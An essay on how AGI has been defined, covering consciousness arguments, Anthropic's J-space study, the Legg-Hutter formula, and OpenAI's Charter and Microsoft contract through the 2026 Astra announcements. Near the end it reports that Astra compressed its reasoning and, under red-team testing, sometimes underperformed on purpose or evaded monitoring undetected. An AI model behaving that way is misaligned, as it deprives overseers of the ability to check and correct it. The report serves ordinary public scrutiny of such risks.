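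Feser is right about the distinction, but it doesn't establish whether any actual model lacks intelligence. A doctor who distrusts a thermometer reading can check whether a lamp heated the thermometer. With a language model, the obvious suspicion is that it is relying on memorised text, which researchers can check by setting it unpublished problems. If a model solved them all, Feser would need another reason to deny that it was intelligent. His earlier work offers one, arguing that grasping an abstract concept can't be a purely material process. On that view, no computer could ever be intelligent, whatever its test results.

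Tying thought to consciousness doesn't always count against machines. The cognitive neuroscientists Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, quote an essay of the same year in which Douglas Hofstadter writes that when words behave like the things they refer to, thinking is going on behind them, and that "where there is thinking, there is consciousness". Hofstadter infers a mind from how the words behave, whereas Searle inferred from the lack of a mind that the machine's words mean nothing to it.

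### The case for separating them

The philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes consciousness from human-level intelligence. In a 2023 essay on language models, he pointed out that consciousness is in some ways the lower bar, since most researchers think cats and mice are conscious. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that people conflate the two because humans happen to have both, but the two may not always go together. He suspects that consciousness has more to do with being alive than with being intelligent.

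The mouse shows that a creature can have experience without much intelligence. Definitions of AGI raise the reverse question of whether a machine could have great intelligence without experience, and the evidence from humans is limited. People with blindsight, a condition caused by damage to the brain's visual areas, can guess an object's position better than chance while reporting that they see nothing, so some useful processing needs no reported experience. But guessing where a light is is much simpler than planning a journey, and in humans, flexible reasoning like planning does seem to involve information we are conscious of.

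There is also a practical case for leaving consciousness out of the definition. A government that wants to know whether machines will replace accountants or help somebody build a weapon needs to know what they can do, and a machine with no inner life could do either. Whether a machine can suffer matters a great deal for how we should treat it, but that is easier to think about as a separate question.

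### What researchers can find inside a language model

Studies of consciousness in AI rely on another of Block's distinctions, from 1995, between phenomenal and access consciousness. Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience. Information is access-conscious if a system can report it, reason with it and use it to guide action, which researchers can test. In July 2026 a team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported finding something similar to access consciousness in the company's own systems.

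*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) starts from global workspace theory. According to this theory, the brain contains many specialised processes that work unconsciously and in parallel, and a piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace where the other processes can read it.

To look for a workspace in Claude, the team had to find thoughts that the model could put into words. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers and transforms them in a series of layers. At each layer, the researchers measured how slightly changing the numbers would affect the model's chance of producing each word in its vocabulary, immediately or later. They averaged the results over a thousand passages to get, for each word, a pattern of activity that generally makes the model more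 likely to say it. They called the collection of patterns the J-space, after the Jacobian, the mathematical object that records such effects.

The researchers could then read the J-space and change it. In one experiment, described in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), they asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appeared in the J-space, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced it with "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. In another experiment, they gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then named the language as French, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

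The team also removed the most active J-space contents. Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. Humans have a similar division between automatic skills, such as speaking grammatically, and deliberate thought.

None of this shows whether Claude experiences anything, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on that. One of their results also shows that a model's own testimony is weak evidence. When they suppressed the J-space, Claude's descriptions of what it is like to be Claude became flat and mechanical, but so did its descriptions of what an imagined person was feeling. The J-space evidently helps Claude write about experience in general, including experiences nobody has had, as a novelist does for invented characters.

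Outside experts interpret the same findings differently because they hold different theories. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, think that being conscious of something is just having it enter the workspace. Still, Dehaene and colleagues list large differences between Claude and a person, including that Claude has no body, no lasting memories of its conversations and no activity that continues without input. They proposed giving Claude versions of the tests they use on human patients.

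In the same collection, Patrick Butlin and colleagues call the work the most significant evidence of consciousness that this kind of research has yet found in language models, but they remain highly uncertain whether the models have experiences. They also want more evidence that the J-space is one unified workspace. Their main worry is that scientists built these theories to explain the difference between conscious and unconscious states in humans, who are all alive. A theory could therefore omit living cells from its conditions and still work for people. Seth is among those who think living cells may be necessary. A rival account, recurrent processing theory, requires signals to loop back to earlier stages of processing, which appears to rule out a standard language model.

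Anthropic chose the commentators and has a commercial interest in how people see Claude, so independent checks matter. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated some of the experiments on a model whose internal workings anyone can inspect, and reproduced some of the findings. More replications would strengthen the case for access consciousness, but they wouldn't settle which theory of experience is right, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether any experiment could.

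The experiments have one consequence for definitions of AGI. If a model can't reason through several steps without something like conscious access, then a hard enough reasoning test already checks for it indirectly, and a definition needn't list it separately. But nobody knows of a task that a machine would fail because it lacked conscious experience.

### Is this moving the goalposts?

The dates count heavily against the charge of moving the goalposts. Jefferson made his demand in 1949, before any computer could hold a conversation, and Searle published the Chinese room 42 years before ChatGPT. The best-known people who hold this standard have also been consistent. Searle said the same about Deep Blue in the 1990s as he had about programs in 1980, and Penrose and Feser were arguing that computation isn't thought long before language models could write an essay. Their reasons don't depend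 on how well machines perform.

The requirement is much harder to defend when we ask what would satisfy it. Jefferson gave no way to distinguish feeling grief from signalling it. Searle named a condition, the causal powers of the brain, but he never identified those powers, so an engineer who had duplicated them would have no way of proving it. Feser's earlier arguments exclude computers in principle. Dehaene and Naccache answer the question best, because they say which functions they are looking for and how to test for them, and a machine could pass. People who require experience beyond those functions may be right about what matters, but no observation could change their verdict of "not yet AGI", so they can't expect others to treat it as a finding.

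Not everyone who raises consciousness today has raised it as consistently as Searle did. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, told Musser that when many people now say "AGI", they are asking whether a system is conscious or has a soul. He has argued since 2023 that AGI is already here, so he has a stake in describing his opponents this way, and he names none of them. Some may have always assumed that a machine able to talk like a person would also have feelings like a person's, and so never listed feelings as a separate requirement. Others may have taken up consciousness only when chatbots became good. Someone who said in 2015 that fluent conversation would be enough, and now requires an inner life as well, can't be defended by pointing to Searle's consistency.

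## The first definitions of AGI, 1997 to 2007

The people who introduced the term AGI wanted to describe what machines might be able to do, and had little interest in the dispute over consciousness. But they all described machines that act, so people who require agency today can claim that it was part of the idea from the beginning. This is fairly easy to check, because the early definitions are short and usually came with an explanation of what they were for.

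### Gubrud's automated war machine

The first known definition of AGI comes from *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about weapons by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. He presented it at a conference on molecular nanotechnology, the hypothetical ability to build things molecule by molecule using tiny machines that copy themselves. Gubrud feared that countries with such machines could build enormous arsenals in as little as a day, and that each would want to strike before its rivals did. He saw AI as another route to the same danger.

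Gubrud's "advanced artificial general intelligence" had to rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge", and be usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. It did not have to imitate the brain, and it did not have to be "conscious" or have any other ability that its work didn't require. His examples of that work included running a mine or a factory, flying an aeroplane and planning a battle.

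Gubrud didn't list autonomy as a condition, but his examples imply it, because a machine can't run a factory if it has to wait for approval of each step. His argument works best if the machines have no goals of their own. He thought people had always limited the scale of war, because they get tired, make mistakes and resist "being herded into senseless wars". Once computers replaced them, a government would have a war machine it could order into action "without delay or resistance". A machine with its own goals might resist, as people do. Gubrud mentioned the fear that machines would escape human control, but as a possible result of their improving themselves, not as part of the definition of AGI.

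### A name for a neglected kind of research

The AI researchers who made the term popular had not read Gubrud's paper when they adopted it. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about building machines with broad abilities, at the human level and beyond. As Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, its working title was "Real AI", which he knew would be too controversial. He emailed friends to ask for a better title, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel didn't love the name, but he liked the alternatives less. He learned of Gubrud's paper a few years later.

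Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for roughly the same thing, but Goertzel disliked calling existing systems "weak", since Deep Blue was strong at chess. "Strong AI" was also Searle's name for the claim that a suitably programmed computer would have a mind, and philosophers used it in that sense. The word "general" had the advantage of recalling the *g* factor, psychologists' name for whatever makes people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Goertzel admitted that no real system would ever be totally general and that nobody had a clear idea of what "intelligence" means. He also had doubts about "artificial", because AGI "isn't just about building systems to be our tools".

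In the preface to *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), Goertzel and Pennachin complained that most AI research produced programs for specific tasks, such as diagnosing diseases or driving cars. They wanted to name the research that tried to do something else. They rejected "human-level intelligence" as a name because people are much better at some tasks than at others, which makes it hard to say what the human level would be for a machine that works quite differently.

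Their definition is the best evidence that AGI included agency from the start. It describes AGI, "loosely speaking", as systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts. The systems must also learn to solve problems they didn't know about when they were created. A library catalogue's description of *Artificial general intelligence* (2007) uses even stronger terms, giving the aim of the research as "autonomous, self-reflective, self-improving, commonsensical intelligence".

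The preface doesn't make clear how much "autonomous self-control" requires. The term seems to cover both a system that plans its own week of work on an assigned project and one that drops the project for something it finds more interesting. The editors also praise the mathematical work of two contributors, Marcus Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, as a reasonable abstract account of general intelligence. Hutter's mathematics doesn't require self-understanding, so the editors evidently didn't consider every item in their loose definition essential.

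### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg then worked with Hutter on a precise definition. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they began with definitions of human intelligence, mostly by psychologists, and looked for common features. The definitions shared the idea of an individual who interacts with an environment, succeeds at some goal and copes with situations that nobody could fully anticipate. Legg and Hutter condensed this to "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

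To make this mathematical, they described every task as an agent and an environment taking turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, it should always guess one. If the coins are biased, a good agent will eventually notice and change its guess.

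Legg and Hutter didn't want to assume that a machine could understand instructions, so they conveyed the agent's goal by rewarding the right behaviour, as people do with dogs. The agent always tries to get as much reward as possible, but what earns a reward depends on the environment. For example, it could be winning a game or solving a puzzle.

An agent's intelligence is then its performance in all possible environments, added up with more weight on the simple ones:

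$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, and $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is its score.
- $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and that never pay out more than 1 in total.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect, on average, in that environment. It lies between 0 and 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
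- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

The measure of complexity is called Kolmogorov complexity. A string of a trillion zeros is simple by this measure because a very short program can print it. A long string of random digits is complex because usually no program much shorter than the string can print it.

Legg and Hutter needed weights because infinitely many environments can't all count equally in a finite sum. They gave simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. If an intelligence test gives the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. The formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also produces those four numbers, but then gives 58. We choose 10 because its rule is simpler. An agent that also prefers simpler rules will tend to do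 well in simple environments, and so score higher under this weighting.

### An example with two environments

Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 2 and 5 bits. Their weights would be $2^{-2} = 1/4$ and $2^{-5} = 1/32$.

| | Weight | Agent A's expected reward | Agent B's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-bit environment | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 5-bit environment | 1/32 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
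| Weighted score | | 0.206 | 0.156 |

Agent A scores 0.8 × 1/4 + 0.2 × 1/32, or about 0.206. Agent B scores 0.5 × 1/4 + 1.0 × 1/32, or about 0.156. B has a perfect score in the complex environment and a higher unweighted average (0.75 against 0.5), but A wins because the simple environment counts eight times as much. A's lead of 0.3 in the simple environment adds 0.075 points, more than the 0.025 that B gains from its lead of 0.8 in the complex one.

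An agent therefore can't make up for failing in many simple environments by excelling in one complex environment. Legg and Hutter apply this to Deep Blue, which would earn a high reward in the chess environment and very little anywhere else. Chess is complex enough to have a small weight, so Deep Blue's total is very low. They rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards after which observations, because that program can learn a little in almost any environment.

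Legg and Hutter weight environments by how complex they are to describe, which is different from how hard it is to succeed in them. An environment could be full of intricate patterns and still give the maximum reward whatever the agent did.

### Objections to the weights

The length of a program depends on the computer it is written for. Legg and Hutter measure an environment's complexity on a chosen "reference machine", an idealised computer that can run any program. On a different reference machine, some environments would be simpler to describe and others more complex. Legg and Hutter point out that this difference is limited, because any such machine can imitate any other by running a translation program. Switching machines therefore can't raise the complexity by more than the length of the translator.

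That protection is weak for simple environments, because the weight halves with each additional bit of description. Suppose that on another reference machine the first environment takes 5 bits to describe and the second takes 2. Agent A now scores 0.075 and agent B about 0.266, so B now counts as more intelligent even though neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter admit that changing the reference machine can change the ranking of agents. They expect the effect to be small for very capable agents as long as the machine is simple, but say that nobody has found an elegant solution. In the same list of the measure's merits, they claim that it "does not depend on any subjective criteria", which is hard to accept when somebody has to choose the machine.

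*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions in a wide range of environments, but makes the more basic objection that Occam's razor doesn't justify the weights. The objection seems fair, because someone who wants to know whether a machine could manage a hospital has little reason to care most about the environments with the shortest descriptions.

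### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had described some years earlier. It starts by treating every environment in the set as possible and the simpler ones as more likely. As observations come in, it gives more weight to the environments that fit them. Before each action, it works out what could happen under every available course of action in every environment that is still possible, then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward.

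No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every input. For the same reason, an ordinary agent's score can't be calculated exactly. Legg and Hutter accept this and say they have defined intelligence without providing a test for it. A test could generate random programs as environments, try the agent in each, and weight the results by program length. Legg and Veness (2011) later worked on a practical version in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

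Hutter had designed an ordering of agents with AIXI at the top, and the formula is derived from that ordering, so AIXI's perfect score is not independent evidence for the formula. However, there are proofs that AIXI would eventually perform as well as possible in any environment where a general agent can do so. An agent with a very high score would be extremely useful, whether or not one calls it intelligent.

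### Nilsson, Wang and Goertzel

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, suggested replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". As quoted in Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*, he wanted AI programs that could "perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans", and he proposed measuring progress by the fraction of those jobs they could do. The sample of jobs in his lecture slides includes receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer and hotel-style housekeeping cleaner, so his standard covered physical work as well as office work.

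Nilsson called his target "human-level AI", but others have treated it as a definition of AGI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's survey *What is AGI?* (2013) ranks Nilsson's test as more demanding than one Goertzel proposed in 2012, in which a robot enrols at a university, takes classes as human students do and gets a degree. Most jobs require some autonomy. A receptionist, for example, can't ask the manager how to answer every caller. But employees normally work towards their employer's goals, so Nilsson's test requires an AI to set its own goals only to the extent that particular jobs do.

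Pei Wang's definition of intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources is older than the term AGI. Legg and Hutter quote a version of it from 1995, so Wang can't have added the adaptation requirement in response to language models. He was still defending the definition in 2019.

Legg and Hutter think the part about resources is either unnecessary or wrong. It is unnecessary if every real machine has limited resources. If somebody invented a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent just because they had resources to spare. They add that we wouldn't call a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

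Wang's definition concerns the conditions under which a system has to cope. The rat is a good argument against dividing intelligence by brain size, but his definition doesn't do that. AIXI shows how far apart Wang's definition is from Legg and Hutter's. It has the highest intelligence possible under theirs, but it depends on unlimited computation, so it never faces the shortage that Wang considers essential. The same goes for Ned Block's machine with its gigantic table of stored replies. Legg and Hutter say they "simply do not care" whether a successful agent uses such a table. But their formula does reward learning quickly from experience, which François Chollet later made central to his own definition.

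Goertzel's shortest definition, from 2006, is "Achieving complex goals in complex environments". It is close to Legg and Hutter's, though it stresses complexity where they stress variety. It omits self-understanding and self-control, which both appear in the preface he wrote with Pennachin at about the same time. People can therefore quote Goertzel to argue either that he required autonomy or that he didn't.

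### Whether the early definitions required agency

The answer depends on which of the three senses of agency one means:

| | Goal-directed action | Autonomy | Self-set goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang (1995) | Implied | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Gubrud (1997) | Implied | Implied by his examples | Not required |
| Nilsson (2005) | Implied | Implied by most jobs | Not required |
| Goertzel (2006) | Required | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
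| Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) | Implied | Required | Unclear |
| Legg and Hutter (2007) | Required | Part of breadth | Not required |

All of these definitions require goal-directed action, but very simple systems can meet that requirement. Peter Voss, who contributed *Essentials of general intelligence* to the 2007 book, defined intelligence as "an entity's ability to achieve goals". He put thermostats at the bottom of the scale, although a thermostat only maintains the temperature a person has set, and he granted that they hardly deserve to be called intelligent.

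Legg and Hutter define "agent" just as broadly, as any system that takes the history so far and produces an action or a set of probabilities for different actions. They say it could be a program that prints the digits of a number, or a human pushing buttons. A chatbot fits easily if we treat the conversation as the history, the reply as the action and the user's rating as the reward. So the word "agent" in their definition doesn't show that they meant to exclude systems that only answer questions.

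They did think that a good test should involve acting. In the C-Test, one of the tests they reviewed, the test-taker sees a sequence such as *a, d, g, j* and has to give the next letter. They objected that nothing the test-taker does affects what comes next, and wrote that succeeding in the real world requires one "to be more than an insightful spectator". They wrote this 15 years before ChatGPT, so the demand to test AI systems in environments that respond to them is not new.

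The formula accounts for autonomy through its range of environments. In one example, an agent at a playground gets a small reward for resting at the bottom of a slide. Climbing earns nothing, but sliding down on the next turn earns a larger reward. An agent that looks only one turn ahead will nearly always stay at the bottom. Other environments need much longer plans, and Legg and Hutter refused to limit how far ahead an agent should look, because some task would always need more. An agent that can't manage long tasks therefore loses points but doesn't fail outright, which supports the view that autonomy is part of breadth.

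Legg and Hutter treat self-set goals quite differently, because the reward comes from outside the agent. In an environment that rewarded only chess, Hofstadter's imaginary program would lose points for turning to poetry. They recognised that human rewards are partly internal, such as the pain of touching something hot, and said that a more accurate model would have a separate "goal system" to provide the rewards. But they wouldn't give the agent complete control over its rewards, because a perfect agent could then give itself the maximum all the time, which they compared to taking drugs.

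A defender of self-set goals could reply that when Legg and Hutter generalised from people to machines, they kept the idea of achieving goals but lost the idea that the goals belong to whoever achieves them. One of the definitions they collected, from the psychologist Robert Sternberg, describes intelligence as skill in achieving "whatever it is you want to attain in your life". Psychologists writing about people rarely needed to specify that the goals were the person's own. This argument could justify a different definition, but it can't show that Legg and Hutter's included self-set goals, because they discussed where the goals should come from and chose the environment.

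Their formula also sets no score at which an agent counts as an AGI, though it can rank two agents, at least in principle. So nobody can use the formula alone to announce that AGI has arrived, or accuse a critic who accepts it of raising its threshold. Nilsson's fraction of jobs has no agreed pass mark below 100% either, but people can at least count jobs.

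## OpenAI's definition and its contract with Microsoft

Nilsson wanted to judge machines by the share of human jobs they could do. OpenAI adopted a similar standard in April 2018 in its Charter, a short statement of principles that defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) quoted those words the same month, so OpenAI didn't add them later.

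A great deal of money soon depended on this definition. OpenAI put almost the same words into its contract with Microsoft, whose rights covered only technology OpenAI built before reaching AGI.

### Autonomy and economic breadth

As Business Standard points out, the definition requires an AGI to be capable of many kinds of work and to do that work without a person directing every action.

The Charter doesn't explain how much independence "highly autonomous" requires. The phrase most naturally means that the system can carry out long jobs without step-by-step direction. Nothing in the text suggests that it must also set its own goals. An accountant can outperform her colleagues while doing the work her employer assigns, and a company that sells AI to businesses would have little reason to want a product that pursued its own goals instead of its customers'.

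"Most" is also unclear, since it could mean most jobs, most hours or most wages. Suppose a law firm employs six cleaners at $30,000 a year and four lawyers at $150,000. A machine that outperforms only the lawyers can do 40% of the firm's jobs, but those jobs account for 77% of its pay.

Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, raises another difficulty in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026): what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. She doesn't mention one awkward consequence. If machines make translation almost free, it becomes a smaller part of economically valuable work, and a machine that has mastered it gets less credit. Falling prices would then produce the AI effect even if nobody changed their mind.

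OpenAI has also described AGI without mentioning autonomy. When OpenAI (2019) announced its partnership with Microsoft, co-founder Greg Brockman wrote that an AGI would master more fields than any one human, and reach the level of a world expert in them. He compared it to "a tool which combines the skills of Curie, Turing, and Bach". This description requires less independence than the Charter, because a tool doesn't have to work unsupervised, but far more expertise, because few paid jobs require anything like Marie Curie's ability. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* gives a third description, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Johnson objects that this doesn't specify which humans, at what tasks, or with what tools.

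### The contract, from 2019 to 2026

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and became its preferred partner for selling what Brockman called "pre-AGI technologies" in his announcement. The contract stayed private until 2026, when it became an exhibit in a trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page agreement uses the Charter's definition, but in the singular ("a highly autonomous system").

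The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, one of the best-known critics of current AI, objects in *The Five Stages of AGI Grief* that a company could automate every job using a different specialised program for each. That would transform the economy without producing anything general. The Charter's plural "systems" arguably allows this, but the contract ruled it out by requiring one system that could do most of the work.

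VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six-member board will decide when we've attained AGI* quotes OpenAI's explanation that its nonprofit board would decide when it had attained AGI, and that Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover an AGI. OpenAI could therefore limit Microsoft's rights by declaring that it had met a vague standard. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* points out that OpenAI had an obvious incentive to declare AGI as early as possible and regain control of its technology, while Microsoft had just as clear a reason to make that difficult.

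Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI, also stood to gain from a low standard for AGI. Freethink's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and claims it has achieved AGI* describes his first lawsuit, which alleged that the company's GPT-4 model of March 2023 had already reached AGI, in which case OpenAI should not have been licensing it to Microsoft. The dispute reached a jury in 2026. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury found Musk had sued too late, so it did not decide whether GPT-4 was an AGI.

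The companies reportedly added a financial test in 2023. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum profits it had promised its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The news site The Information reported the test in 2024, based on documents that OpenAI had given to investors, and Willison (2026) quotes that report in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

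Marcus calls this definition absurd because Apple's iPhone would have qualified as an AGI long ago. His example works only if profit was the only test. The Decoder, summarising the same report, describes the $100 billion as an addition to the requirement that the system outperform humans at most commercially valuable work, which an iPhone does not do. On this account, the 2023 terms made AGI harder to declare, which suited Microsoft.

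The figure seems to have come from investors' expectations. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target close to that amount. A clause that stops OpenAI from cutting off its investors before it can pay them makes commercial sense. Calling the result "AGI" was misleading, but the two companies were protecting an investment and did not need to define intelligence.

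In a new agreement announced on 28 October, OpenAI (2025) gave up its power to decide alone. It could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. The announcement didn't name the experts or describe how they would test a system. Microsoft also obtained rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any built after AGI, so it had less to lose. Three things still depended on AGI:

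- OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
- Microsoft's Azure service would remain the only cloud platform selling direct access to OpenAI's models until AGI.

On 27 February, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft confirmed in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for applying it had not changed. Under new terms that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, its payments to Microsoft no longer depend on AGI. They continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032, but other companies can now obtain one too.

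The April announcement doesn't mention AGI, and Willison infers from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause no longer applies. Brockman later confirmed that AGI no longer triggered anything in the contract.

The day before the new terms came out, OpenAI published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which repeats the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone but doesn't define the term. In *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), heise online interpreted the document as a shift away from AGI towards questions of power. However, OpenAI did not withdraw its Charter, whose definition of AGI was still on the company's website in September.

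### The announcements of September 2026

Brockman, now OpenAI's president, made his claim about GPT-6 Astra at a press briefing on 3 September. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes an account of the briefing from the news site The New Stack. Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When someone asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term was no longer a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He ended with "Welcome to the AGI era."

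It is unclear how much Brockman was claiming. Business Standard notes that OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials. But Brockman went beyond saying that AI has become more useful. He also told the reporters that in a few years people would probably date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to this model.

Information Age reports that Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast. Siegler thinks Brockman treated it as one, and calls the company's approach flippant.

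Jensen Huang, whose company NVIDIA is a major partner of OpenAI, was more definite and wrote that AGI had arrived with Astra. But according to Business Standard, he had already said in March that he thought AGI had effectively arrived, which, if true, would mean that Astra didn't bring it about.

### Replies from Marcus, Walsh and Goertzel

Marcus replied that declaring AGI without first defining it confuses the debate. According to the Mexican magazine Expansión's summary of his reply, he accepts that Astra has made important advances in some areas, such as programming, but argues that it still falls short of conventional definitions. His own definition, published in May 2023, describes a "flexible and general" intelligence, with "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond)" a human's. Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg approved it at the time, and Peter Voss later accepted it.

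Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis also proposed concrete tests as part of a bet they offered Musk. A machine would have to watch a film and explain the plot twists and the characters' motives, and do the same with a novel. It would have to work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. In the hardest test, it would have to turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form a computer can check.

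Marcus insists that his goalposts haven't moved, and the record mostly supports him. His definition appeared more than three years before Astra. Anyone who accepts the claim in Musk's lawsuit that GPT-4 was already an AGI could object that the definition came two months too late, but in 2014 Marcus had already proposed understanding complex stories and arguments as a challenge for AI. His requirement of "reliability comparable to" a human's is weak because he sets no error rate, while the film and the kitchen are much clearer tests.

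His account of how others changed their definitions is less accurate. OpenAI's economic definition dates from 2018, so it can't be part of the "mission creep" that he says followed the company's February 2023 description of AGI as systems generally smarter than humans. He is right that the economic definition departs from the flexibility that many AGI researchers cared about, although in 2005 Nilsson had proposed a test based on jobs.

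Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched "all human cognitive capabilities". He offered to eat his hat if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Anyone with access to the model can test that claim. But his standard is much stricter than OpenAI's. Employers don't pay for most of what eight-year-olds do, so a system could fail at all of it and still outperform adults at most jobs.

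Goertzel, who has been using Astra, told Musser that it does nothing he couldn't do himself, although it works faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first comment is a poor objection to a claim of human-level ability, because a machine that did everything a skilled researcher does, only faster, would outperform the researcher at paid work. The comment about creativity is more serious, but he didn't mention creativity in his short 2006 definition, and he would have to explain how anyone could recognise the spark. He may have meant it only as an impression of the model, not as a requirement for AGI.

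### Astra and the Charter's two conditions

OpenAI's own test results show that Astra is more autonomous than the company's earlier models. Business Standard reports that once a user gives it a goal, Astra can fill in forms, research a topic online, build a website or install software largely by itself. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a process with several steps.

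These results fall far short of what an employer would expect of someone working alone. If a job consists of five computer tasks in a row, and Astra has a 72.6% chance of completing each one with nobody correcting its mistakes, it will finish the whole job only about 20% of the time (0.726⁵). The real figure could be higher, because Astra may correct some of its own errors. But a manager who doesn't know which tasks have gone wrong has to check all of them, which removes much of the benefit of autonomy. Tasks that take Astra 40 minutes also don't measure how it would manage a project lasting several weeks.

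There are reasons for caution about OpenAI's figures. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that after the launch, the company changed its stated rate of Astra making things up from 4.2% to 2.0%, then changed it back. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford University, attributed OpenAI's shifting results to "benchmaxxing", or rerunning a test with small changes in search of the best score. On a different test, the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured a rate of 51% for Astra, a large improvement on Sol's 92%. Because the tests differ, the 51% doesn't prove OpenAI's figure wrong.

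The evidence on economic breadth is weaker. Live Science reports that Astra ranked well below Sol on GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis's test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations. Astra also did worse than Sol at customer support and scientific programming. We can't judge how Astra compares with people from its ranking against other models, or from OpenAI's scores unless people attempt the same tasks. None of these tests includes physical work. Brockman cited a near-perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, but those have even less to do with jobs, and the organisation behind them says it is not claiming that Astra is an AGI.

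On the published evidence, Astra doesn't meet the Charter's definition. It has come closer on autonomy than on breadth, where nobody has shown that it outperforms people at most paid work. A critic who says Astra isn't AGI because it can't yet be trusted to work alone is using a requirement that OpenAI published more than four years before it released ChatGPT.

OpenAI says that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol because it has learned to compress its reasoning, which leaves less for people to read afterwards. According to Business Standard, when testers tried to provoke bad behaviour, Astra could sometimes underperform on purpose or evade OpenAI's monitoring without being caught. Live Science reports that safety concerns have since led the company to abandon its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. A future model might be able to do most jobs unsupervised without its maker trusting it enough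 to let it. The Charter doesn't make clear whether such a model would count as "highly autonomous".

### Whether OpenAI lowered the standard

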